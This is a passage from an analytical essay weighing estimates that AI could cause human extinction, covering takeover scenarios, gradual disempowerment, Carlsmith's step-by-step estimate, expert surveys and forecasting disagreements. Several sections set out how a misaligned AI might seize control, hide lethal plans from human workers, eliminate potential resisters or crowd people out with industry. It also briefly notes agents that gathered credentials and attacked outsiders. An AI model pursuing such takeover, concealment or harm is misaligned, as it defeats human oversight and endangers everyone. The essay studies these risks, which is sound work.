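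These models knew a great deal about biology, but this led to little practical success. They often gave wrong answers on the task that required the most technical analysis, and novices may have been unable to recognise the mistakes. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. People who used AI more did no better on the easiest core task than those who used it less. Over the eight weeks, AI users became less confident that it was helping.

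The trial counts against claims that the models of mid-2025 could turn a beginner into a competent virologist, but too few people finished for it to rule out a smaller effect. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the rates they observed, they had a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. They also warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, because AI models and people's skill in using them were improving quickly. The models in the trial were well out of date by late 2026.

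In other ways the tasks were easier than a real project. The researchers supplied an equipped laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and never required anyone to combine the steps. Trained scientists might gain more from AI than novices do, because they can ask better questions and notice errors, and a group like Aum Shinrikyo could recruit them. The trial therefore tests only part of Nielsen's argument. It did not examine how an attacker would reach isolated communities, which would still be an obstacle for even the most skilled attacker.

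### Objections to RAND's method

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that campaigns on these risks, objected in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (June 2025) that Vermeer's team had considered only means that people already know about. The Observatory sees no reason why a far more intelligent system would limit itself to nuclear weapons, disease and climate change. It argues that predicting what such a system would do amounts to trying to look inside a mind much smarter than one's own.

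The criticism is fair when applied to RAND's hypothesis, since three cases can't show that no scenario exists. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review in a Cambridge journal, covers a wider range of causes that researchers consider plausible, including past natural cataclysms that might wipe out humanity if they happened today. But the possibility of unknown methods doesn't show that an AI would find one that works. A reader of the Observatory's post asked for one example of a strategy RAND had missed. Any new weapon would also have to reach the same isolated groups, so much of the calculation about who would survive applies to it too.

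Each side accuses the other of relying on claims that nobody can test. Vermeer calls forecasts of extinction "prophecies", according to the Los Angeles Times, because they depend on untestable assumptions about how events will unfold. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News that scientific claims must be open to disproof. RAND's hypothesis meets that standard, since one good scenario would refute it. But the team had to decide what counted as conclusive, and they kept the hypothesis after finding a potential falsification.

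RAND also analysed the threats mainly one at a time, although the researchers recognised that a capable attacker might combine them. Each method would then have to reach fewer people, but a method that destroyed factories or power stations could also deprive the attacker of what it needed for the others. The researchers also warned that a population large enough to recover might still die out, because it would be far more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. That danger could last for centuries, since a community of 5,000 that grew by 1% a year would need about 530 years to reach a million.

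The Observatory's other main objection is that RAND asks whether an AI could kill everyone directly, when an AI would more likely take control first. RAND's disease scenario does include later attacks on survivors, so it doesn't require everyone to die at once. But those attacks would happen in a collapsing world, whereas an AI already in secure control would have no need to hurry.

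## Gaining control first, and whether extinction would follow

The Existential Risk Observatory bases its argument that an AI would take control first on how conquerors behave. Conquerors usually disable enough of the opposition to convince the rest that resistance is hopeless, then rule the people who remain. An AI that did the same would face a much easier task than killing everyone directly, and could cause extinction later by any method.

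### The example of Rotterdam

The Observatory's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam on 14 May 1940. It killed about 1,150 people in a country of 9 million, or about one in every 7,800 inhabitants, and the Netherlands then surrendered. If the whole world surrendered after losing the same share of its population, about a million people would die. An attack that killed 99.99% of humanity would kill nearly 8,000 times as many and might still not cause extinction.

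But the bombing didn't conquer the country by itself. The German army had already overrun much of the Netherlands in four days of fighting, more than 2,000 Dutch soldiers died in the campaign, and Germany was threatening to bomb Utrecht next. An AI would need some equivalent of that army before a million deaths could persuade everyone else to give in. The conquest was also temporary. The Dutch government carried on the war from London, and Germany lost the country in 1945.

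Germany also depended on the people it had conquered. Dutch officials, police and railway workers mostly kept doing their jobs, and most of them could expect to live if they obeyed. An AI that still needed human workers would have to offer them a similar prospect of survival. People who believed that obeying would get them killed would have much less reason to surrender, so an AI with lethal plans would have to hide those plans. However, an AI might hold power for much longer than Germany did. It wouldn't age, and if it controlled the whole world, no foreign army could remove it.

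The occupation does support the Observatory's view that control makes mass killing easier. The German authorities used Dutch population records to find Jewish residents, and murdered about three quarters of the country's 140,000 Jews. But the Nazis wanted to kill them, and an AI in control of the world would also need a motive for killing people, or a project that killed them as a side effect.

### Why an AI in control might kill people

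Ryan Greenblatt gave three possible reasons why an AI taking over might kill many people in Redwood Research's 2025 *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. One is that killing them might help the AI seize or keep power. This applies most to a fairly weak AI, which couldn't be confident of winning otherwise. Nate Soares makes a similar point in *But why would the AI kill us?*, asking why an AI would leave "clever antagonists" behind it. Even defeated people might build a rival AI.

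Because people feature so heavily in its training, an AI might also have goals about them that are as bad for them as death. For example, it might aim to alter their minds without consent, which Greenblatt counts as death if the change is drastic enough. He thinks such goals are possible but unlikely.

He considers industry the largest danger. An AI that wanted to build as much as possible could take the land, energy and air that people need, without any wish to harm them. Heat alone could be enough, because almost all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. Each extra watt per square metre of the Earth's surface eventually warms the planet by roughly 0.8 °C. To produce 12 °C of warming, enough to expose most inhabited places to heat that people can't survive unaided, industry would have to release about

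(12 / 0.8) × (5.1 × 10^14 m²) ≈ 7,700 terawatts

Humanity now uses about 20 terawatts, so this is about 380 times as much. Energy use would take 300 years to reach that level if it grew 2% a year, but less than nine if it doubled every year. The oceans would delay much of the resulting warming. Solar panels on the ground would add far less heat, since they mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the surface anyway, and an AI could put its factories in space. But if its industry did heat the planet, the effects would reach even islands and forests where an attacker would struggle to find the inhabitants, so an AI could affect everyone without searching for them.

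### Why it might leave them alive

Keeping people alive might cost an AI very little. Greenblatt estimates that it would probably delay the AI's industrial growth by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. If the AI expected to use resources from far beyond the solar system for billions of years, the delay would cost it well under a billionth of the total. Preserving the Earth's environment as well would probably also cost less than a billionth. The AI would spare people if

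w > c

where w is the value it places on their survival, as a share of everything it could achieve, and c is the share it would lose by sparing them. A very slight concern for people could therefore be enough. Greenblatt thinks an AI might acquire such concern in training, or spare people because it expected to trade with other beings who cared about them, such as aliens.

The argument depends on c being tiny, and c would be much larger for an impatient AI. If the AI valued results 1% less for each year it had to wait, a year's delay would lose it about 1% of the total, ten million times as much as a billionth. Competition between AIs could also make c larger, if any AI that paused to protect people lost resources to its rivals. Or an AI might never get round to protecting people, as human organisations often neglect easy goals that matter very little to them.

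Greenblatt puts the chance that an AI would care at least slightly about people at about 85%. One reader of his notes put it at no more than 10–15%, arguing that developers who could make an AI care about people in the right way would probably have prevented the takeover too. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that such slight concern would save anyone. They argue that an AI that liked having something like people around would probably prefer a version it had designed, much as people bred dogs from wolves. They have found a real gap in Greenblatt's argument, because a concern would protect existing people only if it were about them. But their argument doesn't show that AIs would lack such a concern, and training on human writing gives them at least some chance of acquiring it.

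Survival could also be miserable. Greenblatt notes that an AI that cared only slightly about humans might boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter.

### How long trade would protect people

An AI that cared nothing for people might still keep them alive because it needed their work. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, uses a model of bargaining to examine how long that protection would last. People and an AI divide one unit of resources. If people get a share x, their welfare is

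1 − e^(−sx)

where s is the productivity of resources in human hands. Before AI, people have all the resources and s is 1. AI raises s, so people can match their old welfare with a share of only 1/s. If AI makes resources ten times as productive, they need a tenth.

The AI's dependence on people is represented by θ (theta), the fraction of its full productivity that it could keep up without them. Suppose that people can't damage the AI and that their share of 1/s is enough to sustain the work it needs. Then a deal can leave both sides better off than they would be without each other only if

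θ < 1 − 1/s

If s is 10, such a deal is possible until the AI can do 90% as well without people. An AI that didn't need people would agree to give them a tenth of the resources only if they could threaten it with losses greater than a tenth of its potential output.

Mohseni assumes that more capable AIs will depend less on people and be harder for people to hurt. The model shows what would follow from that assumption, but not when, or whether, it will come true. Mohseni also cites the economics writer Noah Smith, who argues that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything, because the supply of AI would be limited. Smith makes an exception for the case where energy can be turned into more computing power, since starving people to make more AI might then be profitable.

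The model also implies that a powerful AI with insatiable goals would need to be almost perfectly aligned to keep people as well off as before. This is compatible with Greenblatt's claim that slight concern might be enough, because Greenblatt is considering what would keep people alive, while Mohseni is considering what would preserve their standard of living, which takes a substantial share of the available resources. An AI could keep everyone alive and still leave them much poorer than they are now.

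### Estimates of the odds

Several people have estimated how likely a takeover would be to kill everyone, or most people, but their definitions differ.

| Source | Condition | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, 2025 | Misaligned AIs seize effectively all power | Every human is dead within 300 years as a result | 25% |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | The same | Share of people now living who die | 50% on average |
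| Paul Christiano, 2023 | AIs that neither share human values nor care much about helping people govern the world | Most humans die | 50% |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Someone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods | Everyone dies | Almost certain |

Greenblatt estimates a 15% chance that industry would cause extinction, a 4% chance that an AI would want to kill everyone, and a 5% chance that the struggle for power would do it if industry didn't. Combining these as independent risks gives

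1 − (0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95) ≈ 22%

which is close to his overall figure of 25%. In the remaining 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, which brings the average to about half of humanity.

Christiano's figure comes from two estimates, a 22% chance of takeover and an 11% chance that most humans die because of one. He counted deaths within ten years of AI making human labour obsolete, and by "most" he meant more than half. He gave no separate figure for extinction after a takeover. In a reply to Soares's post, he wrote that a takeover had "more like a 50% than a 99% chance" of involving billions of deaths. He thought survival would depend mainly on AIs caring a little about people.

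Yudkowsky and Soares are far more confident. According to the critical essay *against if anyone builds it everyone dies*, they treat extinction as "approximately a guarantee" once someone builds such AIs. Their claim also includes the takeover itself, whereas Greenblatt's figure is conditional on a takeover.

There have been no AI takeovers on which to base these figures. Greenblatt calls his notes "pretty low-effort", and Christiano said readers should treat his percentages as having half a significant figure. The two men's estimates are similar, but they only weakly support each other because both rely on the idea that an AI's slight concern for humans might be enough for it to spare them. The estimates are most useful for showing that even people who take the risk of AI takeover seriously disagree about whether extinction would follow.

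### Losing control without a takeover

People could also lose control without any AI trying to seize it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. If AI gradually replaced human work and judgement, that need would disappear. No single system would need a wide reach, because businesses, governments and individuals would install AI everywhere themselves.

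People earn money by working and influence production by spending it. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US economic output, and about 60% of output pays for labour. If AI did most of the work, people would lose most of this income unless they owned the AI or governments redistributed the profits. Companies that insisted on human decisions would lose business to faster competitors. More and more production might then serve AI systems.

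Culture has also depended on people to pass it on, so a belief that destroyed the communities holding it would usually die out with them. If AI systems could create and spread ideas among themselves, a harmful ideology might persist without human followers. AI could also test many more ways of exploiting people's weaknesses and produce harmful ideas faster than societies learned to resist them.

States need citizens to pay taxes, run offices and serve in the police and army. Police officers and soldiers can refuse orders, and a government that mistreats too many people risks a revolt. AI could weaken each of these constraints by producing the revenue, doing the paperwork and operating the weapons. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, which gets much of its income from sources such as oil and therefore depends less on its citizens' taxes.

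As a remedy, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend for money on a state that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that protecting people in one part of society can in this way make them more vulnerable in another. They distinguish *relative* disempowerment, in which people may be prosperous but have a shrinking share of influence, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy.

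*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risk from accumulative risk. Decisive risk is the risk that one superintelligence with pervasive reach abruptly ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Accumulative risk comes from many AI systems that each disrupt a limited part of society. The harms are smaller, but together they weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse it can't recover from.

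Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Manipulation, surveillance, unemployment and insecure devices have already weakened institutions when an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, false information obstructs the response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, by contrast, the economy may keep growing, so people might never face a crisis that alerts them to the danger.

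### From disempowerment to extinction

The last step of the slow route, from disempowerment to extinction, has the least argument behind it. Kulveit and colleagues say that permanent, worldwide disempowerment "could plausibly lead to human extinction" because people need substantial resources to flourish. AI systems might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, or the economy might stop maintaining the supply chains that keep people alive.

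High prices could plausibly kill many city dwellers, but they can't starve a village that grows its own food. Somebody would have to take its land or make the environment uninhabitable. To cause extinction, the slow route would therefore have to end much as a takeover would, with industry growing until there is no room for people.

Dividing power among many companies and AIs may remove one protection. A single AI that had taken over could decide to spare everyone and give up little by doing so. If thousands of competing companies and AIs shared power, each might lose business by leaving land or energy for people, and none could protect people on its own. They would need a law that applied to all of them and a way to enforce it.

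Kulveit and colleagues quote a much stronger view from the AI researcher Andrew Critch. In 2024 he estimated a 50% chance that people would gradually hand control to AI and that this would lead to extinction through pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or a combination of these. He thought the handover would most likely happen between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. His scenario requires industries that can sustain themselves without people, so his dates depend on automation speeding up enormously.

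Rentier states offer some evidence about governments that don't need their citizens' taxes. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes taxing AI before governments lose their incentive to look after people. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but this is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments spend heavily on citizens' health care and education while allowing them little political power. Norway, which was already a democracy when it found oil, has remained one. These cases support the worry about relative disempowerment much more than the claim that it would lead to extinction. However, human rulers live among their citizens and need many of them, which might not be true in a fully automated state.

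Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. Interconnection explains how a collapse might spread, but the pandemic killed less than 1% of humanity and most supply chains recovered within a few years. Her definition of an existential catastrophe also includes permanent decline, so she doesn't need to show that everyone would die.

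### Whether people would correct course

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that both accounts describe feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out resistance, which might slow it down. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers did the same in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Jedlička expects more conflict as AI threatens the jobs of skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise.

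History is good evidence that people would resist, but weaker evidence that they would succeed. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' effect was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues also expect resistance, but fear that governments could use AI to predict and stop protests. *Gradual Disempowerment* proposes remedies, including limits on AI ownership and faster democratic processes, though it says nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping disempowerment.

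Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be the same everywhere, because the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI and protect workers differently. Kulveit and colleagues answer this kind of hope by arguing that countries that limited AI might fall behind those that didn't. A cautious country could lose its influence this way, but its people wouldn't necessarily die. Humanity would avoid extinction if even one country kept enough land, food and security.

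Owners might provide another check. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that AI agents act through companies with human owners, who would have little reason to let an AI spend company assets on its own aims. The proposal leaves other kinds of disempowerment to politics. An owner's self-interest helps guard against an AI diverting money, but it offers no protection if replacing every worker is profitable. Ownership doesn't guarantee lasting power either. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of England's landed aristocrats, who started out with most of the wealth but lost influence to industrialists. Many aristocrats stayed rich, though, which again fits relative disempowerment better than extinction.

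People would have to keep correcting AI for as long as it kept changing. In another part of Mohseni's model, AI variants that keep more resources for themselves spread faster than those that share. Aligned AIs then survive only if developers, monitors or customers reliably penalise the others. Politicians may also act too late. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) treats such short-sightedness as a cause of humans' gradual loss of power.

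Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegating decisions to AI doesn't by itself amount to permanent disempowerment. People may still have the right to decide, other ways of doing the work, and institutions that can change the arrangement. But they could lose the skills needed to use these options. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models this danger and concludes that a society that delegated its work to AI for a decade might need centuries of practice without AI to recover. It recommends regular "fire drills", in which people work without AI, much as US regulators encourage airline pilots to practise flying manually.

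The drills are a sensible precaution, but the estimate of centuries is doubtful. In the model, people relearn a skill at a rate that depends on how much of it they still have, so those who have lost almost all of it hardly improve. But students start with almost no skill in medicine or engineering and become competent within years if they have teachers, books and equipment. A society that kept these could probably recover much faster than the model predicts, unless the AI systems running its economy prevented it.

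## How the steps combine into a probability

A single probability of extinction has to combine judgements about an AI's aims, the spread of its effects, human resistance and the last survivors' chances. Some researchers estimate the probability of each step and multiply the results, while others use surveys to ask experts directly for the final number. RAND's team declined to give a probability. Published estimates range from well under 1% to near certainty.

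### Carlsmith's six steps

Joe Carlsmith published the best-known step-by-step estimate in 2021, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for Open Philanthropy. He estimated the probability that, by 2070, AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe by seeking power that nobody meant them to have. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion, and that make plans and understand the world well enough to see what power would do for them. Each of his percentages assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

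| Step | Estimate | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
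| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the total to 5%, then raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. Greater confidence that people will build such systems could account for most of that rise. If the first two steps were certain and the others stayed the same, the total would be 9.9%.

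Carlsmith's original 5% estimate is for disempowerment, which people might survive. If a quarter of takeovers led to extinction, as Greenblatt estimates, the chance of extinction would be about 1.3%.

His fifth step depends most on reach. A trillion dollars is about 1% of what the world economy produces in a year, so an AI could do that much damage and still be very far from controlling everyone. To get from one to the other, it would have to spread further, gain physical means and defeat everyone who tried to stop it. If p is the chance that it succeeds, and Carlsmith's other figures stay the same, the total is

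0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × p × 0.95 ≈ 0.128 × p

| Chance that power-seeking grows to disempower humanity (p) | Total |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% |
| 40% (Carlsmith) | 5.1% |
| 90% | 12% |

Two people could therefore agree with Carlsmith about everything else and still reach totals that differ 18-fold. Changing the third step, on how hard it is to build safe systems, would affect the total just as much, because Carlsmith gave it 40% too. Reach matters so much to the result because informed people disagree about it so widely, not because the formula gives it special weight. Even if p were 100%, the total would be only 13%, so anyone who expects a catastrophe must also disagree with Carlsmith about other steps.

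### Whether multiplying gives the right answer

Multiplying is correct only if each estimate takes the earlier steps into account:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A)

Carlsmith set out his estimates in this form, but it is hard to imagine properly what the world would be like after several unlikely things had happened. Suppose that advanced AI is either hard to control or easy to control, and that nobody knows which, so each has a 50% chance. If it is hard to control, each of five steps towards disaster has a 90% chance of happening. If it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Every step then looks like an even bet in advance, and multiplying five even bets gives 3%. But the true chance of all five is

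½ × 0.9⁵ + ½ × 0.1⁵ ≈ 30%

If the first step happens, AI is probably hard to control, so the chance of the second step rises from 50% to 82%. Dependence between the steps can also lower the risk. A trillion-dollar disaster would frighten governments into acting, which might make the next step less likely.

Yudkowsky calls the general mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. Almost anything looks unlikely if someone divides it into enough stages and gives each a moderate probability. For example, ten stages at 80% each multiply to only 11%. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall, and Trump won. One surprising result doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, but a candidate who survives the first few stages is plainly stronger than he had seemed.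 Silver later admitted that he had handled the forecast badly.

Dividing an argument into steps doesn't necessarily make the total probability low, however, because someone who thinks every step is close to certain can assign each one a high probability. Carlsmith invited other researchers to review his report, and their totals ranged from far below 1% to more than 75%.

A single chain also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. Carlsmith's covers AI that seeks power against its developers' intentions. It doesn't cover a person who uses an obedient AI to kill, or a society that gradually hands over control. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that extinction could also happen without a separate stage in which civilisation collapses, so an argument that required a collapse first would miss some paths. If three independent routes had chances of 5%, 3% and 2%, the chance of at least one would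 be

1 − (0.95 × 0.97 × 0.98) ≈ 9.7%

Stories create the opposite problem, because detail makes them more believable but less probable. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in the coming year. The typical answer was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would break off relations, and the typical answer was 0.47%. The second event can't be more likely than the first, because it can happen only if the first does. A vivid scenario such as the one about Sable may have the same effect on readers.

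### Starting from past events

One can also skip the steps and ask how often comparable events have ended badly. The economist Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, did this for superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that surpasses people at most kinds of mental work. His estimates of the chance that it would cause human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined the comparisons. He offers these figures as a rough starting point that people should adjust.

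The estimate depends heavily on which comparison one uses. When a much more capable species appears, the share of other species that it drives to extinction ranges from zero to 67%, depending on which animals one counts. The highest figures come from large animals that died out soon after humans arrived. Freitas-Groff's weighted average is 6.7%. For known threats to humanity, such as asteroids and biological attacks, his average is more than a thousand times lower.

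He also compares AI with earlier inventions that seemed threatening. Under the statistical assumption he uses, if n such inventions have appeared and none has caused extinction, the estimated chance for the next one is

0.5 / (n + 1)

This gives about 6% if there have been seven such inventions, and 0.6% if there have been 81. The answer therefore depends heavily on which inventions count as threatening. The record is also one-sided, because nobody would be alive to count an invention that had caused extinction.

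Critics call this kind of argument "reference-class tennis", since each side can answer one comparison with another. Freitas-Groff thinks the exercise is still useful because it shows which comparison a high or low estimate relies on. People who think mainly of what humans did to other animals should be more worried than people who think of past technologies. His averages were 16% to 26% for the share of humanity's resources that AGI would control and 0.03% to 4% for extinction. The difference fits the view that gaining wide influence is much easier than killing everyone, though a share of resources isn't a probability of takeover.

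### What surveys have found

In the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts exchanged arguments and had incentives to make them persuasive. One question was whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. The median superforecaster gave this a 0.38% chance, and the median AI expert gave it 3%. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* mentions only the 3%, as if it were the tournament's overall result.

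Neither group persuaded the other much, and later events haven't settled which was right. In 2025 the institute checked the tournament's short-range forecasts and found that both groups had underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. Superforecasters had expected an AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts in 2030, but it happened in 2025. But participants who did better on the short-range questions were neither more nor less worried about extinction than the rest.

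The most widely quoted figures come from the research group AI Impacts. Katja Grace, who works there, has led its survey of AI researchers four times, according to the group's *FAQ*. The group ran the latest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports that the team invited 19,874 people who had published at leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them.

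The survey's main question was what probability researchers put on "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces this wording from the 2023 round. The median answer rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%. In Hanania's chart of what is evidently the same survey, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the lowest quarter of answers are 1% or less.

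This result is good evidence that worry about AI is common among researchers, not just a few activists. It is much weaker evidence about extinction. The question combines extinction with disempowerment and sets no deadline, so a researcher who expected people to lose power in the 23rd century but live comfortably could truthfully answer 90%. It also doesn't specify how the outcome would happen. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in an earlier round and regretted it, partly because the survey specified no mechanism. Grace replied that it is still important to know whether most researchers think the risk is a concern. Both points are fair, but without a specified mechanism, the survey can't show whether respondents had considered how far an AI system's influence could reach.

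Small changes in wording also alter the answers. In the 2023 round, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found that between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the question. The median answer was 5% for the general question and 10% for a narrower one that named human inability to control AI as the cause. Different researchers answered each version, but as groups they made the same mistake as Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters.

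Questions about timing show an even larger effect. In the latest round, the median researcher expected a 50% chance by 2042 that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. For automating every occupation, the date was 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a similar gap of more than 69 years in an earlier round, and warns that people who are optimistic about AI's potential may be more likely to answer. But Portfolio reports that the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to.

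The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a standing panel of AI experts. In its 2025 results, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* summarises, the median expert predicted that by 2040 AI would be comparable to a "technology of the century". A quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by the same year, while another quarter gave 30%. These answers bear on Carlsmith's first step, but they aren't estimates of extinction risk. IDM reports that another panel, of 272 experts, put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 above 10% for 18 kinds of risk. Those aren't estimates of extinction risk either, because a million deaths or $100 billion in losses counted as a catastrophe.

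### Who answers, and by when

Self-selected groups give much higher figures. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the median audience member gave a 40–60% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment before hearing the speakers. The campaign group Palisade Research published interviews with 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies. It found them through its own contacts and says they aren't representative. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more and called that absurdly high.

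A median also leaves out people who refuse to give a number. When the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* asked 50 researchers and experts how likely extinction or a comparable loss of control was before 2050, three mathematics professors at Chalmers University said 60–80%. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that others thought the risk was low and a third group said nobody knew enough to estimate it.

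Asking more people or models for a probability doesn't necessarily add evidence, because they can repeat figures they got from others. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes putting AI Impacts' question to 241 language models from 33 developers. According to the paper, the answers aren't independent judgements, because the models probably repeat expert surveys from their training data.

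Deadlines differ as much as the groups do. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade wasn't unreasonable, but that nobody knows how to estimate it. Ten per cent in a decade is about 1% a year. If that rate continued until 2100, the total would be about 54%. Carlsmith's original 5%, spread evenly from 2021 to 2070, is about 0.1% a year, and most of that probability is for outcomes that leave survivors. Nobody expects the risk to stay constant, but two estimates of 10% can describe very different levels of danger if their deadlines differ.

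### Why sceptics and worried experts still disagree

The tournament left open whether the two sides had simply failed to understand each other. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested this with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The participants were 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts concerned about AI. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

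The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics had little to do with the concerned group's change. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

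Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Disagreement about whether powerful AI will arrive doesn't explain it either. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, slightly higher than the concerned group's 88%.

Rosenberg and colleagues found four long-term disagreements behind much of the gap:

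- how long it would take AI to far surpass humans in every relevant field;
- how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to extinction;
- whether killing every human would remain difficult for an advanced AI;
- how well society would respond to the danger.

Only the second step is about aims. The third and fourth are directly about reach, since they concern whether an AI's effects could reach everyone and whether people could stop it. The first is partly about reach. Some sceptics argued that an AI would need strong physical abilities as well as mental ones to do severe harm, and that a long list of tasks would still require people.

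Several moderate disagreements can produce a gap this large. The final medians, 20% and 0.12%, differ by a factor of about 167. If the groups differed by a factor of 3.6 on each of four steps, for example 60% against about 17%, their final estimates would differ by about the same factor (3.6⁴ ≈ 168). Persuading the sceptics about reach alone would then narrow the gap but leave the groups far apart.

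Timing also accounts for some of the difference. The concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The groups gave fairly similar chances, 40% and 30%, of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years. But such outcomes included halving the population or making people's lives miserable, so the similarity doesn't mean that the sceptics expected extinction eventually.

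Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would influence them more than theory. In the incidents of 2026, agents demonstrated some of these abilities by gathering credentials and attacking outsiders, but they still depended on their developers' computers.

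The groups also differed in how they treated long arguments. Sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, and doubted that reasoning through many theoretical steps was a good way to forecast. Concerned participants gave such reasoning more weight, and pointed to the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived. These starting points are hard to test by 2030, which may be why two months of discussion changed so little.

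### Mapping the arguments

Another study, *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), compared opponents without bringing them together. It used several language models to analyse interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, which often features AI researchers and executives. The models broke each argument into premises and classified them as facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions or values. Two people checked the results for a sample of 30 speakers.

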